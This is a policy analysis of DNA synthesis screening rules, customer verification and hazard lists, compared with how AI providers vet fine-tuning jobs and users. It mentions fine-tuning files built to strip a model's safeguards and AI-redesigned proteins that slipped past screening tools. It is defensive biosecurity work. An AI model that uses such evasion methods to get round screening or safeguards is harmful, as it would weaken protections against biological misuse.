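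Suppliers that sell mainly to local customers have no such incentive. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The total is much higher than IFP's 200 companies, presumably because it includes firms that make only short pieces.

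The policy also makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the agency has enough money to do the work in so short a time. The 2024 framework supports his doubt, since NIST was supposed to produce specifications for that one too. If NIST verifies only a few screeners by October 2027, the government will have to choose between postponing the rule and enforcing it on buyers who have very few places to buy from.

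A bill in Congress, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening from 2027 to 2031, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* shows that the House considered the bill in July 2026 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate received it on July 21. Even if the Senate passes it, Congress would still have to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

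A later president can also revise or cancel NSTM-6. Outright abolition seems unlikely, because the two most recent administrations both wanted screening as a condition of research funding, despite disagreeing on much else. But even a change to a better policy can do damage by delaying the requirements. NSTM-6 is stronger than the framework it replaced, but it won't fully apply to grantees until almost two and a half years after the original start date.

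Esvelt also finds some key terms vague, thinks the threshold does too little about divided orders, and expects a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gronvall objects that the policy covers new benchtop synthesisers but not the many already in laboratories. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. This seems to conflict with IFP's finding that almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA, though both could be right if the other methods mostly produce lesser dangers. In either case, Gronvall's case for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness holds, and that spending would also help against natural outbreaks.

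### Bills that would cover every buyer

Two bills would remove the dependence on federal funding. One is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations on the security of DNA and RNA synthesis. Its definition of a "covered provider" includes anyone who makes and sells synthetic nucleic acids to people in the United States, so the duty would fall on the seller regardless of how the buyer is funded.

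*Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, lists the bill's other main provisions. The bill would set up a system for checking suppliers' compliance, with audits and adversarial tests, and would order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers. The Commerce Department would also have to list sequences of concern, with particular attention to those that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. In a statement quoted in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026), Cotton promised a "flexible and agile approach". The bill provides some of that flexibility by leaving the details to regulations, which the department can change without going back to Congress.

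The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on August 31, 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) gives its purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests a similar reach, with Congress regulating trade in DNA rather than attaching conditions to grants. NTI says that each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to merge them. In NTI's preferred version, verified screening would apply to every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, including for sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have one year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years.

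Neither bill has made much progress. S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and H.R. 10197 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both will lapse if they don't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI has evidently accepted that they will need to be reintroduced, because it is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress.

Some states have also tried to regulate DNA synthesis. California passed a law in 2022 that requires one of its public university systems to buy from suppliers with safeguards and asks the other to do the same. A 2021 Maryland bill would have gone further, requiring suppliers to be certified and fining them up to $1,000 a day for operating without certification. Gronvall testified in favour of the bill. The state's technology industry association opposed it, arguing that screening needed a federal rule rather than a patchwork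 of state rules, and its sponsors withdrew it. Legislators in California and New York have since proposed new bills.

Calls for a federal law grew much stronger in June 2026, when an open letter asked lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), in a biotechnology trade magazine, the letter was published on June 3 and its signatories included life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from a think tank that helped organise the letter, also lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

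The AI executives had clear reasons to support screening. Their models may help people design or build dangerous organisms, and screening makes it harder to turn a model's answer into a physical sample. It also requires nothing of them, since somebody else has to do it. The DNA manufacturers' signatures are more persuasive because these companies were asking for a duty on themselves.

The UK government published voluntary guidance in October 2024. It resembles the American guidance of 2023 but adds a few measures, such as asking customers to update their details every 18 months. Mehta and Hopkins note that funding does not depend on following it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU. National authorities would audit suppliers, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's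 annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins reported in October 2026 that the proposal was still under consideration and expected to be adopted in 2027. If it passes in that form, it will cover the private buyers whom NSTM-6 omits.

### Why careful suppliers want a law

A DNA supplier that screens has a reason to ask for regulation, because screening costs money and a competitor that skips it can charge less. NTI reports that the preamble to NSTM-6 also describes responsible firms having to compete with firms that do without safeguards.

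Falling DNA prices have made the burden of screening worse. Suppose an expert's review of a flagged order costs the supplier $60. If the price of the gene falls from $1,000 to $70, the review goes from 6% of the revenue to most of it, and the customer still has to wait for it. When HHS asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening had risen sharply as a share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA, because synthesis kept getting cheaper while expert staff did not. Free screening software now reduces the cost of the first check, but someone still has to investigate the matches.

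A company that screens DNA orders pays for the screening, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Screening gives the supplier some protection, because a disaster traced to its DNA could ruin it. But a disaster traced to any supplier would hurt the whole industry, so a supplier that spends heavily on screening can still be harmed by a careless competitor. In the meantime, it loses business to competitors that spend less.

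Still, voluntary screening achieved a good deal. The larger suppliers adopted it before any government asked, rejected a cheaper version in 2009, and mostly kept screening. But it couldn't bring in companies that chose not to screen. By 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins, the major suppliers commonly screened, while smaller ones remained inconsistent. If IFP's modelling is right about how little partial screening achieves, those smaller suppliers matter a lot.

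A mandate has its own competitive problem. Large suppliers can spread the cost of compliance over many more orders than small ones can, so a law that careful incumbents request may also protect them from new competitors. To address this risk, Mehta and Hopkins propose a larger market for independent screening services, so that a small supplier can buy screening instead of building it. They also warn that mandates can become paperwork exercises if nobody can measure whether the screening works, which is a good argument for funding NIST adequately before enforcing a mandate.

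### The law on fine-tuning jobs

NSTM-6 and the two bills regulate DNA, RNA and the machines that make them, so they don't apply to companies that fine-tune models on customers' files.

General AI laws come closer to requiring companies to screen fine-tuning jobs. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk to evaluate those models, including with adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. A company that lets customers retrain such a model would have trouble arguing that the retrained versions were irrelevant to its risk assessment. But the Act does not specifically require the company to inspect each customer's training file or test each fine-tuned model before release.

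The customer could in principle acquire duties too, by becoming the provider of a new model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, the rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Fine-tuning on the console company's few hundred conversations about Xbox would use far less than that, as would fine-tuning on a file of ten examples designed to remove a model's safeguards.

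California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that commits in its framework to screening fine-tuning jobs must then screen them, but the law as signed does not require developers to make that commitment.

Neither law therefore sets a duty comparable to that of an Adherent Supplier, which must put every order above a fixed size through a screener that someone else has verified. Another country or an industry regulator may have gone further. A model provider that dropped its file check would not break either law by that act alone, unless it had promised the check in its published framework. In Europe, though, it might have to show that it was controlling the risk in some other way.

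## Verifying the customer

A vaccine laboratory and a would-be attacker may order the same piece of a virus, and sequence screening can't distinguish between them, so DNA suppliers also verify customers. NSTM-6 will make this a condition of selling to federally funded researchers in the US. Model providers have started vetting some customers too, but mainly for access to their most capable models, not for fine-tuning.

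### What DNA suppliers have to establish

Suppliers give every customer a light check, and a more thorough one if the customer orders a sequence of concern. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), suppliers should collect at least a name, affiliation, address, phone number and email address for every order. Software has to do most of the checking because some suppliers receive too many orders for staff to do it. It can email the customer a link to click, or compare the email domain and delivery address with those of the stated institution. The supplier can also check that the payment details match, and look for the customer's name on government lists of restricted people and organisations.

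A biologist who orders a gene for a fluorescent protein will hardly notice any of this. If she orders part of a dangerous virus, the supplier should also verify her legitimacy. ASPR's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) defines this as reviewing information that would authenticate her as "a legitimate member of the scientific community". Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a guide to the framework that NSTM-6 replaced, calls for checking both the person and the institution. The person must belong to a legitimate institution and have a legitimate need for the material. The institution must have legal standing and either a life sciences mission or another relevant use for synthetic DNA. If the supplier can't confirm that the customer is legitimate, it should refuse the order.

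EBRC accepts registration with the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American work on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, as sufficient evidence by itself. A grant number or research plan needs other supporting evidence. That seems right, since a genuine grant number shows that a project exists but not that the order is part of it.

The Johns Hopkins guide also requires that neither the person nor the institution raise any "red flags". The supplier generally looks for things that don't fit together, such as contact details that contradict each other, an institution with no apparent use for DNA, or a stated purpose that doesn't suit the sequence. A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove bad intent, since someone who has just changed jobs may have given an old address.

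The thorough check is hardest on people who work alone. ASPR leaves some room for them, listing an institutional affiliation "if applicable" and a biosafety officer "if available". EBRC's stricter rule would have suppliers refuse any order for a sequence of concern unless the customer names someone at their institution responsible for biosafety or biosecurity. A hobbyist in a community laboratory may have nobody to name. The stricter rule is defensible for pathogen sequences, because working on them with nobody responsible for safety is hazardous even when the purpose is good, but it would be excessive for the fluorescent protein.

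Customers may also object to the questions themselves. ASPR tells suppliers to ask for professional information and to avoid personal information beyond what they need to identify the recipient. This limit doesn't help a company whose research plan is a trade secret, and EBRC warns that some customers will resist for this reason.

Even a careful supplier may not know which person placed an order. In many university laboratories, a senior researcher opens the account and gives everyone else the password. Participants in EBRC's workshops considered requiring a separate account for each user, with a code sent to the user's own device, but expected lab members to approve one another's logins without checking. They also considered having the senior researcher approve every order, but this would delay orders whenever that person was ill or travelling. They judged password sharing extremely difficult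 to stop, and advised suppliers to verify the account holder, who must then know which member of the group ordered what. This mostly verifies the laboratory rather than the person ordering, so a supplier might not notice if an outsider got the password.

A manufacturer that sells to a reseller doesn't deal with the eventual user. The Johns Hopkins guide has suppliers ask whether the customer will pass the material on and, if so, assess the recipient too. ASPR asks scientists who share such material to give it only to verified people with a legitimate use for it. It also asks resellers to do their own screening and verification, but the manufacturer still has to trust what the reseller tells it.

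### How well suppliers judge legitimacy

DNA suppliers have had no common standard for verifying customers. EBRC points out that suppliers were told to "verify" every customer's identity in the 2023 guidance but to "assess" it in the 2024 framework, and suggests that the wording differs because no clear standard exists. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, concedes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers' decisions about customers can involve "subjective judgment calls", and he asks for objective, auditable standards.

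In 2025, IFP staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to their coworking office "with zero questions". One order for a short fragment can't show how often suppliers fail to ask, but a shared office is an unusual destination for Ebola DNA, and a supplier following the official advice should have asked about it.

Acelas and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately people and AI models carry out these checks. They prepared 41 customer profiles, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The screeners had to check each customer's affiliation and email domain, search sanctions lists, and look for publications or patents. According to *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a summary of the study, human screeners had a pass rate of about 80%. The best of five AI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to bibliographic and sanctions databases,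 reached 90%.

The difference in cost was much larger. Screening one customer by hand cost $14.04, or about 16 minutes' work at the study's assumed wage of $54 an hour. When AI gathered the information and a person reviewed its report, the cost fell to $1.18. The saving matters because checking a customer's legitimacy costs roughly ten times as much per order as screening the sequence. The sample was small, though, and one co-author, Kevin Flyangolts, is from Aclid, which sells customer screening.

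Acelas and colleagues measured fact-finding more than judgement, and left people to decide whether to sell to a customer. Two suppliers could agree on every fact about a start-up with one patent and no biosafety officer, and still disagree about whether to sell it a toxin gene.

The AI models also made more mistakes with some groups of customers than with others. They missed more warning signs in the email addresses of Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal addresses. If a supplier treated every personal address as suspicious, it would delay many honest Chinese researchers. Models with access to academic databases ran fewer web searches and so missed patents and news articles. That would hurt scientists in industry, whose work may never appear in a journal.

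### Common standards and credentials

EBRC's main proposal is to require more evidence from customers who order more dangerous sequences. Experts would sort sequences of concern into tiers and decide what a customer must show for each. A gene of unknown function from a fungal pathogen would require less evidence than a sequence from one of the most dangerous viruses. If every supplier asked the same questions, customers would come to expect them, and suppliers could defend themselves against complaints.

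A standard would help less with documents that a supplier can't evaluate. EBRC notes that a young company may be unable to check foreign business papers, especially in another language. To solve this problem, a trusted third party could examine a researcher's work once and issue a credential for certain types of sequence, which suppliers would accept instead of investigating the researcher again. This would be much better for researchers abroad, whose documents would be checked once by somebody able to read them. After one of EBRC's workshops, a group led by SecureDNA, which develops screening technology, began exploring such a scheme.

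Some workshop participants objected that pre-approved customers would become prime targets for phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their login details. Others worried that well-funded laboratories would find it easier to get certificates. Narrow certificates that expired quickly would limit the damage from theft, but laboratories would have to renew them more often, which would again favour those with administrative staff.

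Suppliers could instead ask the customer's biosafety officer to approve the order. That officer should know which projects need dangerous sequences, but may lack the time or expertise to judge a particular one.

### What model providers ask

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in 2025. Someone at the customer's organisation has to present a government-issued identity document before the organisation can use some of OpenAI's advanced models. Like the light check that DNA synthesis companies run on every customer, this ties an account to a real person but does not establish what the person wants the model for.

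The person typing is often one of the customer's users rather than the customer. The console company has one account with its provider, but thousands of players might use its assistant. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI recommends but doesn't require that such a customer attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a code that stays the same for each user, which the customer makes by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, scrambling it in a way that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then recognise a repeat offender without learning a name.

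Customers have a practical reason to include user identifiers in their requests. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets a warning, and if such requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. If the requests carry identifiers, OpenAI can block only the user responsible, and it currently does this for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. Since June 2026, customers have been able to see the blocked requests on a dashboard, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

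OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, even one it blocked by mistake. Users who were rightly blocked can return under new accounts unless the customer prevents it. Anthropic gives similar advice for its Claude models in *API Safeguards Tools*. Passing on hashed user IDs is optional, and Anthropic suggests that customers require accounts and suspend repeat offenders.

An AI company's customer who builds a product for other people is in a similar position to a DNA reseller. ASPR wants resellers to find out who receives a sequence of concern and why. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for less, because the user identifier they request shows only that two requests came from the same user.

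OpenAI does consider legitimacy in its special access programmes. One, for life scientists whose beneficial work needs less restricted services, requires applicants to meet certain criteria. Another, Daybreak, is for people who defend computer systems, and since August 2026 it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models for work such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for people with permission to test a system by attacking it. It requires separate approval and gives access to models trained for the purpose, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. So OpenAI requires more approval for riskier work, much as EBRC proposes for DNA.

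OpenAI describes the identifiers and both programmes as controls on ordinary use of its models, not on fine-tuning. Its process for blocking users covers GPT-5 and later, which its customers can't fine-tune. Organisation verification applies to the whole account, so OpenAI may also be able to use it to identify who is behind a fine-tuning job. But the published checks on fine-tuning jobs cover the training file and the finished model, not the customer.

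For dangerous subjects, Daybreak Red may be a better arrangement than customer fine-tuning. OpenAI does the specialised training itself and then decides who may use the result, so it has no customer files to inspect. But it can do this only for needs that many customers share, so it is unlikely to train a model for one virology group.

### Know Your Scientist

In *Know Your Scientist*, Jonathan Feldman, Tal Feldman and Annie Anton set out a fuller system modelled on the rules against money laundering. A bank must establish who its customers are before serving them, and then monitor their transactions for suspicious patterns. *Know Your Scientist* proposes that companies hosting AI tools for biology, such as protein design tools, do the same.

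A researcher would apply through her institution, which would confirm her identity, her role and her proposed use of the tool. The host would decide which institutions to trust and set stricter requirements for a tool that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model. It would reject anyone who is on government sanctions or terrorism lists or has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

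Once the researcher had access, the host would screen the tool's outputs and compare any alarming ones with her declared purpose. A user developing an influenza vaccine has good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but one who signed up to study mitochondrial genomes does not. The host would also monitor each user over time, and a person would have to review the case before the host suspended anyone.

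Comparing outputs with the user's declared purpose is the best idea in the proposal. A reviewer can often tell whether a new protein is related to the stated project, even when nobody can tell whether the protein is dangerous. The check would be weak if the declaration were vague, because almost any output would be consistent with it.

Researchers without an institution could ask one to sponsor them. The sponsor would vet them, oversee their work and lose standing with hosts if they misused the tool. Feldman and his co-authors treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. This is unfair to independent researchers, because a university would gain little from a stranger's good work and could lose a lot from their misconduct, so it has reason to refuse even harmless applicants.

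The proposal also has hosts share lists of excluded users, so that somebody who loses access to one tool can't simply move to another. But a single host's mistake could then shut a scientist out of the whole field, and *Know Your Scientist* leaves appeals for each host to arrange. Hosts should agree on an appeals process before they start sharing names.

The authors acknowledge that a government could set up a front institution, that a real scientist could misuse genuine access slowly and carefully, and that the system fails for tools anyone can download. The last limitation is serious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so no host could verify the users of most of these high-risk tools.

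Nobody has yet reported a trial of the system, so its detection rate is unknown. It also wasn't designed for general-purpose AI. Feldman and his co-authors argue that people outside research institutions have little reason to use tools that can design a pandemic pathogen, but they accept that much of the public has legitimate uses for ordinary language models. Requiring an institution's approval is therefore easier to justify for a genome design tool than for fine-tuning a chatbot.

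### A virologist and a developer

Suppose two customers submit biology-related fine-tuning jobs to a provider that verifies its customers. One is a university virologist who wants a model that summarises influenza papers in her group's format. The other is a self-employed developer building an app that quizzes schoolchildren about microbes.

The provider can confirm the virologist's position from her university email address and publications, and can ask her biosafety officer whether the project exists. The developer of the children's quiz app can prove his identity and show a business registration and an early version of the app. He has no biosafety officer, and if the provider required one, he would have to persuade a university to sponsor the app.

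He would avoid this if the provider divided its checks into light and thorough ones, as DNA suppliers do. The provider would establish both customers' identities, but ask about their purposes only if the file or the finished model raised a concern. Questions about how yeast reproduces shouldn't raise one, but the virologist's file might, because some influenza papers discuss how the virus spreads between mammals. Her credentials would then be useful, since a reviewer could accept material from her that would look strange in a school quiz.

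Verifying the customers can't establish how either model will behave, so the provider should still test both. A customer's identity could reasonably affect how the provider handles a borderline result. The provider might let the virologist's group keep a model that discusses viral proteins more freely than the original, but ask the developer to retrain his. Neither customer would have a good reason to keep a model that had started helping with weapons.

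The provider also won't know who uses the models. The virologist's students may well share her login, as they do for DNA orders. The developer's users are children, so he can't reasonably ask each of them for identification. A safety identifier for each user would at least let the provider notice if one of them kept asking the quiz about nerve agents, without learning the child's name.

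## Lists of dangerous sequences and AI-designed proteins

DNA suppliers question customers closely only when their software flags an order. The software relies on lists of known hazards, and AI tools can now design proteins that look unlike anything on those lists. Two studies led by Microsoft tested whether screening still catches such designs, and the results are fairly reassuring for now. Model providers, however, have no equivalent list for screening training files.

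### How the software compares an order

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to build a protein. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and some can be toxins. Screening software looks for the best match to every stretch of an order above a fixed length, comparing both the DNA letters and the protein they would produce. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so the software checks all six ways to read a double-stranded piece, starting at each of three positions on either strand.

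*Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) describes different ways that screening tools search. Some measure how closely an order resembles known sequences. Others look for exact copies of short stretches, or use a statistical model of the features shared by a family of related genes. The 2023 federal guidance exempted any stretch that also occurs in an unregulated organism, which is sensible because dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless ones.

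A match shows only that part of the order resembles part of something on the list. It doesn't establish that the part is dangerous or that this customer shouldn't have it, so a person has to review it. For example, biologists use the harmless strain *E. coli* K-12 every day, but it has close relatives that make people ill. When NIST tested six screening tools, they flagged harmless sequences 33 times, and 17 of those flags were for K-12 (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025, *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*). If matches were refused automatically, a legitimate laboratory would be denied its order each time a tool made this kind of mistake.

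Laird and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms also tire the reviewers, who may then miss a real threat.

### Who decides what is dangerous

Under the 2023 US guidance, a sequence of concern is one whose best match belongs to an organism or toxin on the government's select agent list or, for international orders, on the list of goods subject to export controls. These legal lists consist mostly of names, which someone has to turn into sequences. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium curates a database for its members, and companies that make screening tools assemble their own databases, some of which are not public.

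Turning names into sequences is difficult. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warned in 2024 that existing databases contain many sequences with wrong or ambiguous labels. Jacob Beal, who develops one of the screening tools, described in a blog post (Beal, 2024) how four toolmakers and two DNA suppliers began by asking which sequences they all considered dangerous. Even this was hard, partly because their tools reported results very differently.

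NIST ran a test to find out how much these differences matter. Its staff assembled 999 fragments, each 200 nucleotides long, about half from genes that help regulated bacteria and viruses cause disease and half from harmless organisms. They removed the labels and sent the set to four toolmakers, then ran two more tools themselves. Every tool had a detection rate of at least 95% and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly. All six tools matched NIST's labels on 923 fragments, and no more than two differed from NIST on any of the rest.

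Laird and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to definitions. For example, a dangerous bacterium might need a certain gene to digest its food. Because disabling the gene makes the bacterium less harmful, one database might list it as contributing to disease, while the maker of a screening tool might regard it as an ordinary housekeeping gene. Developers can sometimes settle such questions through discussion, but not by improving their software. An older version of one tool wrongly flagged more harmless fragments than the others, and it caught up after its developers consulted their competitors and harmonised their databases.

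The test was deliberately easy. NIST chose fragments that it considered unambiguous, and they were four times as long as the shortest that suppliers will have to screen under NSTM-6. Laird and colleagues call passing the test the minimum acceptable performance. A tool that failed would be unfit for use, but passing does not show how well a tool would handle harder cases.

NSTM-6 makes NIST responsible for the official list, but many decisions about what belongs on it have not yet been made. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the earlier framework, officials expected to consider the evidence that a sequence contributes to disease, how easily someone could misuse it, and how widely known its function is. The last criterion makes sense because adding an obscure gene to a list that outsiders may see could draw attention to the gene. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group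 of specialists, is drafting more detailed standards. In *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium*, an appeal on Manifund, it asks for money to finish them and to add pathogens that could cause a pandemic but that no law yet controls.

### Microsoft's tests with AI-designed proteins

Screening by resemblance relies on dangerous proteins looking like ones already listed. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) tested whether freely available AI software could redesign proteins of concern so that DNA suppliers' screening would miss them. The researchers used four screening tools and worked with toolmakers and DNA suppliers.

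The tools could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins, and thousands of variants passed. The team then wrote and deployed updates that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the originals. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which variants would work, so the study measured what the tools would catch but did not establish that the variants were dangerous.

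A later laboratory study investigated whether such proteins would work, using harmless proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) says the study's results suggest that the design software may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past an updated tool.

In their own study, which appeared online in June 2026, Wittmann and Wheeler tested whether the updated tools could also recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. They split about 5,500 sequences of concern, most of them AI redesigns from the first study, into roughly 700,000 fragments, and did the same with about 1,000 harmless sequences. Two of the four tools robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many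 harmless ones, but upgraded versions of both did better.

The researchers scored each tool with a measure that counts both kinds of error, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences the tool flagged, and FN and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences it passed. A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. If a test contained 100 sequences of each kind, a tool that got 90 of each right would score 0.8, and one that got 75 of each right would score 0.5. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8.

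The scores vary widely for products that do the same job. A supplier also can't use them to predict how many false alarms it would get, because the test had about five dangerous sequences for every harmless one, while nearly all real orders are harmless.

Two choices in the study's design probably made the tools look better. At least three of the four tools had already flagged each redesigned sequence when given all of it, so the study measured how well the tools still detect a sequence when given only pieces of it. The study also counted a sequence as detected if a tool flagged any one of its pieces, which is the right rule for a supplier who receives the entire order but not for orders split among suppliers.

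Toolmakers co-wrote both studies, so neither was an independent evaluation. But their involvement is also why the updates reached working products quickly, and they reported weak results along with good ones. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that updated screening works against the design software now in wide use. They expect it to become less effective as that software improves, and want replacements ready before that happens.

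### Judging what a protein would do

The main proposed replacement is function-based screening, in which software predicts what a protein would do and flags it if that function is harmful. The software would flag a redesigned toxin that still poisons cells, even if its sequence were unfamiliar.

No list could be long enough to include every protein sequence that works. A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, so a short protein of 75 amino acids has 20⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷, possible sequences. Abel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one sequence in 100 billion can perform even a simple task such as binding to another molecule. But one in 100 billion would still leave about 4 × 10⁸⁶ sequences, more than any database could hold.

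Abel and colleagues are hopeful because the sequences that work have things in common. A protein has to fold into a suitable shape and put the right chemical groups in the right places, and AI models can learn such patterns from examples. Screening also doesn't require a full understanding of every protein. For each known hazard, it only needs a model that can confidently rule out that a sequence has that particular harmful function. If the model can't, a person reviews the order.

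They would start with well-studied toxins, move on to the proteins that viruses use to enter cells, and leave more complicated kinds of harm for later. Starting with well-studied toxins also limits the risk of the research itself, because their biology is already in the open literature.

The narrow approach could produce many false alarms as the number of models grows. Suppose a supplier runs 100 models, and each wrongly flags one harmless order in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, about 9.5% of harmless orders will trigger at least one flag. Abel and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest combining predictions about several properties of a protein into one profile.

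Some existing tools use elements of function prediction, but Wittmann and colleagues wrote in the follow-up that no full system was ready for everyday use. Experts have not yet agreed which functions to flag. Suppliers may never be able to judge very short pieces by their sequence alone, in which case they will have to consider the rest of the order and what they know about the customer.

### Watermarks

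Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, which watermarks a protein as an AI tool designs it. The system adjusts the choice of amino acids so that they carry a hidden pattern. A DNA supplier with the right key could check for the pattern and confirm that it matches what the customer said about the design. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that the watermark does not affect what the protein does.

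A watermark of this kind shows which tool made the design. If the tool has good safeguards against misuse, its watermark gives the supplier some reason to believe that an unfamiliar sequence is safe, which could save an honest customer from a long review. The watermark can't identify a dangerous protein, and NTI acknowledges that it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse.

The mark's value depends on how many design tools adopt it. For now its absence means almost nothing, because natural genes and designs from other software don't carry it. SynthID Bio is still a proof of concept, so it is less ready for use than the updated screening tools or the tests that NIST has already run.

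### What a list for fine-tuning would contain

Model providers start from categories of harm, of which OpenAI has 13 and Microsoft has four. Each category describes a kind of content, so two people may well disagree about whether a training example counts as "illicit". An entry in a sequence database, however, is a particular string of letters, so two people who compare an order with the same entry will measure the same resemblance.

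A provider applies a category to thousands of examples with a classifier trained on labelled samples. This is closer to function-based screening than to checking against a database. Like the models Abel and colleagues propose, a classifier can recognise harmful material it has never seen, but when it makes a mistake, the customer has no entry to look up and dispute.

A good list of dangerous training examples would be much harder to write than a list of dangerous sequences. Relatively few customers have a reason to order part of the Ebola virus, so a supplier can review every such order without affecting most of its customers. But dangerous facts often appear in innocent text. A training example that explains which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed could come from a safety course for hotel staff, a poison helpline or a detective novel. If a provider put that fact on a list,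 nearly all the customers it stopped would be harmless.

Even for DNA, lists solved only the easier half of the problem. Edward You, who represented the FBI when the government wrote its first screening guidance, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, that officials wanted to know what people were ordering and with what intent. They used lists to address the first question and did much less about the second. For training data, even the first question is difficult, because the customer is in effect ordering a change in the model's behaviour.

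A modest list could still be useful. Providers could keep copies of training sets known to remove a model's safeguards and compare each new file with them. This would catch only people who reuse known material, much as the older DNA tools caught known sequences, but it would cost little to run and rarely flag an innocent customer. Providers could share the list without sharing any customer's data.

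NIST's test would be better to copy. In that test, six DNA screening tools with different databases and methods agreed on 92% of the fragments, and the disagreements showed the tools' developers where their definitions differed. For fine-tuning, a neutral organisation could prepare a mixture of harmful and harmless files, remove the labels, and send them to every provider. OpenAI, Microsoft and their customers would want to know if the two companies' checks disagreed on, say, a quarter of the files.

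The test would need to cover the finished models as well as the training files. Providers can question a model before releasing it, so they have less reason than DNA suppliers to rely on similarity to listed examples.

### How much to publish

People who work on screening disagree about how much of it the public should see. A published list of dangerous sequences lets honest customers check in advance whether an order will be flagged, and lets auditors check whether a supplier has screened for everything it should, but it also gives attackers the same information.

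NIST released its test set publicly. Wittmann and colleagues withheld theirs, including the record of which fragments each tool flagged, and researchers have to request access from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva. Both decisions seem right. NIST's fragments came from natural genes in public databases, so attackers could learn very little from their release. The data from Wittmann and colleagues would have revealed weaknesses in screening tools that were in use.

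In a similar argument, IFP holds that screening can work well without full coverage as long as outsiders can't tell which companies screen, because an attacker then has to worry about every supplier. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, make this "strategic ambiguity" one of four goals for 2030, alongside screening by more than 80% of suppliers. They work at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation that published the same strategy with IFP, so the two sources aren't independent, though the argument is plausible.

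It is hard to reconcile with NSTM-6, under which the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Federally funded scientists can't follow the policy without that list. Some ambiguity about who screens will remain, since an unlisted company may still do so, but it will be harder to maintain. The public list is better because, although ambiguity may deter some attackers, it also hides careless suppliers from customers who would rather avoid them.

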